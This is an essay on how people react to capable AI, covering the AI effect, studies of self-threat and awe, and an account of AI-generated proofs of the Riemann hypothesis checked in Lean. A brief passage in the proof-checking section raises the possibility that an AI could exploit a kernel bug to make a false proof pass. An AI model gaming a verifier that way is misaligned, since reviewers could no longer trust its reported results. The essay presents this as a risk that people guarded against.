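People often stop counting a skill as a sign of intelligence once a machine masters it, a habit called the AI effect. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* gives the usual summary, attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler said he was misquoted and had defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. His version is about people no longer counting a solved problem as one that takes thought, while the usual version is about the problem no longer belonging to AI as a research field.

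Pamela McCorduck described the same pattern in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of AI. Each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics replied that it wasn't thinking.

One reading is that the critics were being defensive and changed their own test to protect their standing once the machine had passed it. Benoît Monin, a psychologist at Stanford, sees this defensiveness in the complaint that an AI system is only doing mimicry and pattern matching. He points out that people also learn by imitation and rely on plenty of shortcuts (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*).

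The other reading is that they had learned something. In 1979, Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue could only play chess. In 1996, after an earlier version of the machine had beaten Kasparov in a single game, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could get round the need for deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". This was a fair conclusion, because his prediction had linked chess to general intelligence and had turned out to be wrong.

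When people adopt a new standard after a machine meets the old one, it helps to check whether anyone had proposed the new standard beforehand. The encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that Go would be even harder to program than chess because its principles are "more qualitative and mysterious" and depend more on judgement. People who turned from chess to Go after Deep Blue's victory in 1997 were therefore not inventing an excuse, since Good had made the argument more than thirty years earlier. A claim in 2017 that Go had never needed much judgement would be harder to defend, because it contradicts what Good said before machines could play the game well.

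Another sign is whether critics judge people and machines consistently. If chess takes less intelligence than people supposed, then playing it well is weaker evidence of intelligence in people too. A critic who dismisses Deep Blue's chess as mere calculation but still takes Kasparov's as proof of genius is probably protecting something they value, unless they can give a reason for the difference. Hofstadter's reason was that the two reached their moves in different ways.

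A machine's success can also raise people's opinion of it. Lee came to think more highly of AlphaGo and credited it with creativity, a quality people had often reserved for humans.

### Raising the value of what is left

Monin and his colleague Erik Santoro noticed that people discussing AlphaGo sounded defensive and quickly turned to what AI could not yet do. They tested this in five studies with 5,111 people. First they listed twenty human traits. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, such as using logic, remembering things and doing computations, and ten as distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love.

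Two hundred people then rated humans and AI on each of the twenty abilities. On average, they rated humans higher on all of them, even doing computations, though only slightly higher on the abilities that humans and AI share. The workers in the January 2023 trivia experiment, by contrast, expected an AI to beat them. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models famous, which may explain some of the difference.

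In the main test, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human traits, such as personality, morality and relationships. Santoro and Monin also considered whether the effect came from seeing human qualities in something that isn't human, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. The effect appeared again when they merely told people that AI was improving.

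The researchers had also expected people to rate the traits humans share with AI as less essential to being human, but this did not happen. People who read about AI thought logic was just as essential as before, and they put more weight on other traits. This counts against the simplest version of the AI effect, in which people devalue whatever a machine can do.

The result is still consistent with both interpretations. Someone who feels threatened might cling to love and humour because machines lack them. But a reader who feels no threat could give the same answers if she takes "essential to being human" to mean "what sets humans apart". Having learned from an article about clever machines that logic no longer sets humans apart, she has good reason to give more weight to the other traits.

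Related studies are consistent with this, though none repeats the comparison with trees. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* argues that AI acts as an outgroup, so dealing with it makes people more aware of what they share with the rest of humanity. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes a study by Kobe Millet and colleagues of how people respond to art labelled as AI-made. People who firmly believed that creativity is uniquely human, and so had the most to lose if the machine's work was good, were more likely to mark the art down and felt less awe when they looked at it.

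Lee seems to have changed his mind about which traits are uniquely human. In 2016 he stopped believing that only people have creativity. In July 2026 he told a business forum that only humans have "conviction, philosophy and narrative" (Jo, 2026, *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo*). In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask what will happen as machines acquire more of the traits people consider uniquely human. People may keep finding new ones, or they may get used to AI's advances and stop looking.

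### Help that nobody asked for

Few people will ever lose a championship to a machine, but many now work beside one that offers to help. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether such offers cause self-threat, the sense that something lowers one's standing or worth in one's own eyes. They asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking for help and others received an offer out of the blue. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". Their average self-threat scores were:

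| | Taylor | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Help they had asked for | 1.83 | 2.37 |
| Help they had not asked for | 2.83 | 2.70 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than requested help, whether it came from ChatGPT or Taylor. ChatGPT was clearly more threatening than Taylor only when people had asked for help; the small difference between them for unrequested help could easily be chance. Harari and Amir suggest that people feel comfortable asking a colleague because they can return the favour some day, which they cannot do for ChatGPT.

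People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help and expected it to be less useful. But whether they had asked for the help explained only about 6 percent of the variation in how threatened they felt.

A second experiment, with 571 workers, used an imaginary assistant built into PowerPoint. The average threat score was 2.47 when people asked for help, 2.93 when the assistant offered it and waited for permission, and 2.84 when it went ahead and drafted the presentation. Asking permission did not make unrequested help less threatening. Both experiments relied on imagined situations. People who use such an assistant every day might stop minding, or might mind more when their boss notices how much of the work it does.

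The workers in these experiments had no reason to think that the machine was far better than they were. Harari and Amir cite a study by Diebel and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to testing how people react when it is. In that study, unrequested help from an AI lowered people's confidence in their own competence, especially when the AI showed a lot of knowledge.

### Does a larger gap hurt less?

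In 1954 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people compare themselves mainly with others of similar ability, and lose interest in the comparison as the difference grows. A runner may brood over losing to a neighbour by a second, but isn't upset when a car drives past. If a superintelligence seemed that far beyond people's own abilities, they might not feel diminished by it.

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found a reversal that looks like evidence for this. They showed 451 people a video of a humanoid robot either dancing, which makes it seem to have more of an inner life, or running an obstacle course. Some participants read that the robot had ordinary sensors. Others read that it could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Everyone then rated people in general on a seven-point scale, on which a higher score meant seeing them as less human, for example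 as shallow or mechanical:

| | Dancing | Obstacle course |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sensors | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Superhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

The dancing robot made people seem less human when it had ordinary sensors. Kim and McGill argue that viewers grouped it with people, and because they thought it had less of a mind than a person, this lowered their view of the whole group. When the robot had superhuman vision, it was too strange to belong to the group, so viewers saw it as a contrast to people, who seemed more human beside it.

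The effect can influence what people do. In another experiment, 280 people read that AI was either very good or rather poor at understanding emotions, and then read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses. They were then offered the chance to win a gift card from either Amazon or Costco. Among those who had read that AI was very good at understanding emotions, 65 percent chose Amazon, compared with 52 percent of those who had read that it was rather poor.

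But the reversal is weak evidence about how people react to a gap in intelligence. X-ray vision is not a form of intelligence, and when Kim and McGill described an AI that was excellent at medical diagnosis but had no emotional skill, participants' view of humans did not measurably change. Kim and McGill also measured what participants thought of other people, not whether participants felt worse about themselves.

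The contrast could work the other way for intelligence. Kim and McGill describe earlier research in which people rated themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, and less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan. The dancing robot with X-ray vision made people seem more human because they already considered it less human than a person. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than people, so by the same reasoning it should make them feel less intelligent, though they might also come away thinking of themselves as warm and funny.

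The reactions of Go players fit Festinger's theory, but they could have other causes. Lee lost to a program that he could still beat once in five games, and described the loss as the collapse of his world. Today's professionals face much stronger programs and use them as study partners. However, a decade separates the two cases, and younger players grew up knowing that machines were better. The programs have also made them stronger players. Lee, by contrast, had expected to win, so the gap he perceived suddenly changed from one in his favour to one against him. That reversal could hurt whatever the size of the gap.

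Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo suggests that expectations matter a great deal. Nobody would have blamed him for losing on even terms, but the handicap made the games winnable, and he set out to win all three. After winning the second, he said that losing it would have been a heavy blow, although the gap in skill between him and KataGo was the same as it had been the week before.

A large gap might also spare people's pride but make a task feel less meaningful. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to evaluate the same slogans for a public health campaign, telling some that a professional had written them and others that an AI had. People found the task less meaningful when they thought the author was an AI, even though nobody had beaten them at anything. Their reaction resembles Lee's complaint about the answer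 sheet more than Kasparov's suspicion of IBM.

An experiment could test whether a larger gap hurts more. Researchers could give people a problem they care about solving, randomly assign them to hear that an AI had done slightly, much or incomparably better, and then measure how they felt about themselves and whether they wanted to try another problem. Until someone does this across a wide range of gaps, the best evidence is Diebel and colleagues' result, which comes from assistants that were merely knowledgeable.

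## What happened when AI produced mathematics that no one could follow?

Go players could read the board when they lost to AlphaGo, but in 2026 mathematicians received results from AI that no person could follow, though computers could check them. The AI systems were not superintelligent, but this is the closest experts have come to facing work beyond their understanding.

### From May to October

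Early in the year, mathematicians could still learn from AI's proofs by reading them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, published in April, describes how Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues used a Google system to prove a simple case of a geometry problem. They followed the proof line by line and saw from it how the general case should work.

The results soon became much more important. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the change to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture is about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I.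 Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians verified the disproof.

OpenAI published solutions to ten more open problems at the start of August. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that about 45 percent came with code for the proof checker Lean. OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

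Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, to be next. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve it but had found a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Fields Medalist Terence Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s in July and to 2035 just before the announcement.

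### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and near a number *x* about one number in ln *x* (the natural logarithm of *x*) is prime. Adding up 1/ln *x* for every whole number from 2 to a million gives an estimate of about 78,630 primes, roughly 130 more than the true count of 78,498. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis implies that the error in estimating the number of primes up to *n* never grows much faster than √*n*, which is 1,000 when *n* is a million. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis as the claim that all points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, apart from some known exceptions, lie on a single line.

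On 20 November, Alpöge released his and Claude's proof as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, with a four-page note but no paper. In the note, he says that producing a huge, unreadable document with all the details would be routine, but that posting one would be inappropriate.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) outlines the main idea. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for certain curves, using polynomials that equal zero at a point many times over. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this property. Claude imitated this property with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over numbers up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand links.

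Alpöge wanted to combine two very different ideas that appeared in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a comparable situation in the full problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him and left him in awe, and he admits he has little mastery of one of the main fields involved. To explain the steps where Claude was the expert, he paraphrases a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense". So when the proof came out, he could not explain all of it, although he had directed the work.

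### What Lean checks and what people must check

Lean checks each step of a proof with a small program called the kernel. The kernel can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the theorem means what its readers think it means. If someone defined the relevant zeros so that no number could qualify as one, Lean would correctly confirm that all of them lie on the line, because there would be none.

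Eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard published four tests for AI-written Lean code. They check whether the theorem written in Lean means what mathematicians intend, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that theorem, and whether it gets through only because of a bug in the kernel. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof had passed all four and expressed "full confidence" in it.

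The first test depends on human judgement, and the mathematicians were fortunate that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. So neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to make the proof easier. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

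Volunteers also repeated the work on their own machines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes checks at the University of Waterloo that covered every file. A second kernel, written independently of Lean's, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on and found no errors.

It was reasonable to worry that the kernel had a flaw. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding such flaws, and Lean's developers had dealt with several that summer. Aaronson thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit one to "prove" something false, though he saw no sign that this had happened and bet that the proof would stand. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, had just created con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false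 theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

Claude wrote most of con-leche under Breitner's supervision, so the same family of models helped write both the proof and one of its checkers. This would matter if con-leche were the only check, but the proof also passed several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. The result could be wrong only if every checker had a flaw that let the error through.

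A successful check can still mislead people who read only the written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written proof published with it. A mathematician could therefore study the written proof closely without learning why the theorem had passed the check in Lean. Alpöge published no written argument, so this problem did not arise.

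A proof that people can read is not necessarily more reliable. On the day of Alpöge's release, Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in it with the help of AI models. The comparison is a little unfair to Masullo, whose draft came out a year earlier than planned.

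### 250,000 pages, or 60,000, or 1,300

Reports of the proof's length vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The figure of 250,000 pages comes from a footnote in which Alpöge says he had a prose version written for his own amusement. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he called the number a joke three days later, and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Reading 60,000 pages would take about 16 years at ten pages a day, which is fast for difficult mathematics.

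But the first version was far longer than necessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that the 76,000-line version passed all six kernels he ran. Volunteers had previously tried to shorten the original by deleting unused code but could remove only about 8 percent, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026).

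Jay estimates that the 76,000 lines would come to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming that 14.7 million lines of the original correspond to 250,000 pages, or about 59 lines to a page. If they correspond to 60,000 pages instead, there would be 245 lines to a page and the shortened proof would take up only about 310 pages. Neither figure is reliable, because Sernau's team wrote the code to be as short as possible, so each line probably needs more explanation than a line of the original. Still, a determined mathematician could hope to read a proof of this size.

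The original was so long mostly because its tools had to be built too. Jay reports that the final argument used only 6.6 percent of the code. Much of the rest was established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. The total of seventeen million lines is therefore a poor measure of how many new ideas people will have to learn.

### An afternoon to check

A short proof can be hard to learn from too. Henry Yuen, who works on quantum information, had hoped to solve one of the ten problems that OpenAI solved in August. It concerns games in which a referee sends separate questions to two players who can't talk to each other, and the players win if their answers fit together. If they can't be sure of winning one game, they should be less likely to win every game when they play many at once. The problem is to show how fast their chances fall as the number of games grows when they share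 entangled quantum particles, which let them coordinate in ways that players without them can't.

In 2016, Yuen proved that the chance falls at least polynomially with the number of games. OpenAI's model proved that it falls exponentially, which can be much faster. As a made-up example, if the chance for *n* games were 1/*n*, it would be 1 percent for 100 games, but if it were 0.9^*n*, it would be about 1 in 38,000.

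In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumed that the AI's proof was correct and thought he might need an afternoon to check its calculations. Although the proof began where his own paper had left off, he could not see why anyone would have thought of trying this approach, what else it might prove, or what it revealed about quantum information. The proof covered routine preliminaries at length but introduced the crucial step without comment. He spent about an hour asking ChatGPT his questions and found the answers frustrating.

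Yuen is one of the people best placed to understand this result, but he thought that even after checking every calculation he would still lack a sense of the idea behind it, which he would need to solve the next problem himself. He wrote this within days of seeing the proof and expected to understand it better with time. A better-written paper might also have helped, since the model had done much better at finding the idea than at explaining it.

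### What people objected to

On the day of Alpöge's release, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argued that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. It also accused AI companies of using such milestones to publicize the superintelligence they want to build. Anthropic had listed on the stock market the day before, though Alpöge rejects any cynical reading of the timing.

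The objection about certainty is weak, because nobody can be fully certain of a long human proof either, and few human proofs have gone through as many independent checks as this one. The objection about responsibility is stronger. A reader who gets stuck on an ordinary paper can ask the author what a step is for. Alpöge has promised to do his best to understand and explain the argument, but he could not yet answer such questions about large parts of it.

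Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, had made a similar distinction three months earlier in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). He says machines can now take over responsibility for correctness, which he calls the cheap half of the work. The expensive half is reading a proof, relating it to other mathematics, repairing it and teaching it. AI companies leave this half to researchers, who may need years to do it and are not directly paid for it.

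In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede question whether such a result does what a proof should. They argue that proofs have historically been things that people can grasp and share. A reader of an ordinary proof doesn't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, because she can in principle check the reasoning herself. Someone who hears that Lean has accepted 17 million lines has only a report that the theorem is true.

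This is partly right. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks, so nobody has to take Anthropic's word for the result. But rerunning them shows only that the theorem holds. De Toffoli and Duede also acknowledge that mathematicians already rely on one another for tools from outside their own fields, and that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

Another objection is that a solution can arrive too early. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker quotes Tao, who points out that mathematicians mostly pose problems because trying to solve them produces new ideas. If a machine supplies the answer without showing how it got there, people may stop trying before they have found those ideas. Tao thinks this could even set mathematics back overall.

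People reacted differently to the machine's ability. Matt Baker, a mathematician, expects AI to become at least as creative as the best human mathematicians. His colleague Josephine Yu told him that AI-generated mathematics does not bring her the same awe or joy, because she used to marvel at the human brains behind the ideas. But Alpöge was in awe of Claude. Having watched the ideas appear one at a time and understood enough to be surprised by them may explain much of the difference.

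### An old standard or a new excuse?

People already held that a correct proof is not enough before machines could prove famous theorems, so critics who say it now are not necessarily showing the AI effect, in which people change a standard because a machine has met it. Collas quotes William Thurston, another Fields medallist, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding". Thurston compared counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. In March 2026, eight months before the proof, Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing fields.

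Collas and Baker also put understanding first, in essays they wrote before the Riemann proof. But their essays are weaker evidence than Thurston's because they date from August and September, when AI had already solved several famous problems.

Denying that the result is a proof at all is a stronger claim, but it also has a history. The four colour theorem states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions share one. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and having a computer check each one. Three years later, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey the whole argument, and that accepting it would change what "proof" means. De Toffoli and Duede are therefore reviving a standard from nearly fifty years ago.

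Most mathematicians came to accept the four colour theorem anyway. In 1997 another team cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier checked the whole proof with Coq, a program similar to Lean. Referees spent several years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, before giving up and saying they were 99 percent sure it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then spent more than a decade producing a version that a computer could check. In both cases, people treated the formal check as a reason to trust the proof more. A mathematician who accepted that reason then but now says a formal proof does not count would need to explain why.

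Critics should also apply their standard to human work. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, takes up more than 10,000 pages across hundreds of papers. Probably nobody has read all of it closely, yet mathematicians call the result a theorem. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that some person understood each part, which was not true of the Riemann proof when it appeared. That position would be consistent, but it concerns what to call Alpöge's files, and the Riemann hypothesis is settled whatever they are called.

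An old standard can also be convenient for people who feel threatened. Baker thinks what many of his colleagues actually value is the sense of illumination that comes with proving something and their position as guardians of an ancient body of knowledge. He believes AI threatens both, and says he is angry and in mourning himself. Someone in that position might care about understanding for Thurston's reasons and still bring it up more often now that machines can prove theorems.

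### Digesting the proof

The comparison with the four colour theorem also suggests that the Riemann proof may become easier to understand. Appel and Haken knew their strategy from the start and used the computer for cases too numerous to check by hand. People have since reduced the number of cases, but reading the rest would explain little. In November 2026, people did not know the strategy of the Riemann proof. However, the proof seems to rest largely on general theories that number theorists already study, so they may be able to learn it like any other difficult argument.

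Mathematicians started trying to understand the results at once. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were. A result about idealised fluids had a readable proof. A new Navier–Stokes proof had a clear strategy but needed proper writing up. The Riemann proof was the least digested, and Tao expected digesting it to take some time. Alpöge predicted that others would simplify it greatly, perhaps immediately. Aaronson thought that explaining and reconstructing its ideas would probably take years, since people work only at "biological speeds".

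Within days, people could outline the proof and say where the difficulty lay, but they could not explain how Claude had overcome it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and describes one hard estimate, followed by two well-understood steps that lead from it to the hypothesis. Rubinstein's guide had grown to 265 pages by 22 November, but it still reduced the main inequality to 13 statements that it did not prove.

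Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, and Sernau's team shortened the proof with Claude, so people are relying on AI to explain what AI did. They can use Lean to confirm that a shorter proof is still valid, but they have no such check on an explanation in English, which could be easy to follow and still leave out the real reason the proof works. A mathematician can guard against this by trying to use the idea on a different problem. Yuen wanted to do this with the quantum result but did not yet see how.

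### Who was left behind

Nearly all mathematicians had correctly believed the hypothesis, but they were wrong about when a proof would come, and even Alpöge did not foresee the route it would take. No one who tried to check the proof by reading it succeeded, but checking it with computers took about a day. At first no one understood the proof, including Alpöge, though within a week number theorists were starting to understand parts of it.

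Much less changed for the general public. Most people could not have followed a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis either, and have always had to rely on experts for such results. This time the experts agreed that the theorem was true but said they did not understand why. Readers who saw only the headline about an "empty triumph" could easily have concluded that AI had not solved the most famous problem in mathematics, although the Lean and Mathlib communities said in their statement that it had.

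People who accepted the result disagreed about how capable it showed AI to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the Riemann hypothesis was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the same methods to work on anything that can be tested, including improving AI itself. Williams thinks Yudkowsky may be right, but also thinks an AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. On prediction markets, the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in about a week. Mowshowitz thought 5 percent had been too low but the jump was an overreaction.

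## When does a machine seem magical, and when does it come to seem ordinary?

In 1946 a computer that could do 5,000 additions a second amazed people. A phone can now do billions, but almost nobody marvels at its arithmetic. Awe has faded even as machines have moved further ahead of people, so whether a machine seems magical must depend on more than how far ahead it is.

### The electronic brain

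ENIAC was an early electronic computer that engineers in Philadelphia had built in secret for the US Army. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, describes how they unveiled it to the press in February 1946. The mathematician Arthur Burks told the reporters he would add 5,000 numbers together and pushed a button, and ENIAC finished before they looked up. It then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds. The shell would have taken 30 seconds to land, and a trained person with a desk calculator would have needed three days to do the calculation.

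Newspapers called ENIAC a "magic brain" and a "wizard", and a Philadelphia paper reported in a headline that it thought faster than Einstein. Its inventors tried to correct this impression. John Mauchly told a school pupil asking about an algebra problem that a calculating machine could do only arithmetic, so a person had to work out which sums it should do. J. Presper Eckert pointed out that all its components had been available for at least ten years. The technology had advanced in small steps, but because of wartime secrecy the public saw the result all at once.

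Manufacturers sometimes encouraged the awe. IBM's president insisted on a stainless steel case with blinking lights to make the Mark I look futuristic, although the calculator was already obsolete when the public first saw it in 1944. But the idea of an electronic brain also made people fear for their jobs. According to an article from Penn State, the industry had to run a public relations campaign against that idea, including testimony before Congress.

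Martin argues that the headlines shaped opinion for decades. When Robert Lee surveyed Americans in 1963, he found that some regarded computers as beneficial tools and others as "awesome thinking machines". People with the second view agreed that computers could think like a human being, had no limit to what they could do, and were amazing enough to "stagger your imagination". The evidence that newspapers caused this is indirect. Martin analysed headlines from 48 articles published in 1946 and 1947, and the first survey she cites came about seventeen years later, when people had also seen many robots in films.

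By ENIAC's 25th anniversary in 1971, disappointment had set in. The New York Times judged that the computer had been less useful than some supporters had expected and far less harmful than its detractors had claimed. Yet Martin reports that surveys in 1971, 1981 and 1991 found that a significant number of people still saw computers as awesome thinking machines. She gives no percentages, so it is hard to tell how far this view had declined.

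Other surveys suggest that only a minority held this view by the 1970s. A Government of Canada (1972) survey found that 60 percent of respondents saw the computer as an efficient mathematical machine and 16 percent saw it as an intelligent one. Only 13 percent said they had ever had direct contact with a computer. Most of the others knew it through what it printed, especially their bills, which may explain why they were not in awe of it.

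Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) asked whether computers were beyond the understanding of the typical person. Among 300 adults, 25 percent agreed and 62 percent disagreed. Among 543 young people, 31 percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed. In schools that used computers for teaching, more than 80 percent of students thought computers were within their understanding. Lessons may explain the higher figure, but schools with computers in the mid-1970s were probably unusual in other ways too.

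Less than a decade after the first microprocessors, Technology Review's *To Teach a Machine* reported that "thinking machines" had lost their mystery now that even blenders and stereos ran on software. Time's *The Computer Moves In* suggested that the computer revolution might be complete only when people no longer found it unusual.

Computers lost their magic partly because people got used to them and partly because they did less than people expected. Only the first is likely to apply to a superintelligence. Some people stopped marvelling at computers because the "electronic brain" of the 1946 headlines turned out to be a fast adding machine. They could start again if a machine lived up to those headlines.

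The statements in Lee's survey have also changed their meaning. In 1963, agreeing that machines could be smarter than people was a sign of awe and probably an exaggeration. About half of American chatbot users now say this of the model they use, and they are right on many tasks, so agreement may now simply be a sober judgement.

### Less knowledge, more magic

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports studies in which people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

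In one study, 1,006 people, representative of the US population, took a 25-question test on AI, then said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as coming up with a funny story or recommending what to do on a date. For each extra correct answer, preference for the AI was 0.1 points lower on a seven-point scale. People who knew less were also more likely to agree that AI "seems like wizardry", but this sense of magic accounted for only roughly 10 to 30 percent of the link between knowledge and preference.

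Tully and colleagues also asked 1,000 people about awe, fear and how capable they thought AI was. Suppose that one person got five fewer questions right than another on the 17-question test in this study. The results imply these average differences between them, again on seven-point scales:

| | Person who knew less |
|---|---|
| AI inspires awe | 0.70 higher |
| AI seems magical | 0.65 higher |
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | 0.45 higher |
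| Readiness to adopt AI | 0.20 higher |
| AI is capable | 0.35 lower |

People who knew less about AI were more in awe of it, even though they thought it less capable. Awe therefore doesn't simply reflect how large a capability gap people perceive, and a poll that measured awe would be a poor guide to the perceived gap, and vice versa. The mixture of awe and fear is not new. Martin quotes Oscar Handlin, who wrote in 1965 that people understood machines by what they did, not how they worked, and so regarded them with both "dread and anticipation".

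Tully and colleagues think a machine seems magical when it does something that appears to require a human quality. If a program can predict whether a joke is funny, someone who knows little about AI may conclude that it has a sense of humour. Someone who knows that it matches patterns in earlier jokes will find it less remarkable.

To test this, they gave each of 1,006 people one of two lists of tasks from the same ten fields. One list had tasks that call for distinctly human traits, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and the other had tasks that don't, such as checking the outlet's sources. For each extra correct answer in the knowledge test, preference for AI was 0.12 points lower on the first list and 0.08 points higher on the second.

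Careless answers could produce some of these patterns, because a person who ticks boxes at random will do badly on the test and score near the middle of every other scale. The researchers screened out people who failed simple checks, such as working out how many eggs are left from a dozen after a four-egg omelette, but these checks would have caught only the most careless people.

Longoni, Appel and Tully warn that demystifying AI may make people less willing to use it, though in an article for general readers (2025) they hope that education can improve understanding without destroying the awe. Their studies measured what people already knew and did not teach them anything, so they don't show what a course would do. Willingness to use AI is also a strange test of whether a course has worked. If knowledge causes the pattern in the last experiment, teaching people about AI would make them less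 eager for it to write editorials and happier for it to check facts, which seems sensible.

A discussion guide in the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) raises a different worry, that selling AI as magic may lead customers to overestimate it. This could happen, but in the 1,000-person study, the people who found AI most magical tended to know less about it, and they rated its abilities lower than the others did.

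Some courses on AI may make it seem more magical. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, report that a day-long seminar on AI left 76 business executives more inclined to believe that automation gives humans "superhuman" abilities and lets them "break" laws of nature. Learning what AI can do may impress people, even though learning how it works makes the same feats seem less mysterious.

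### Machines and gods

The seminar was a side study in a project on religion. Jackson and colleagues argue that people turn to gods partly for help with problems beyond human ability, such as illness or a failed harvest, and that AI makes these problems look solvable. If so, awe at machines would make people less religious even if they did not worship the machines.

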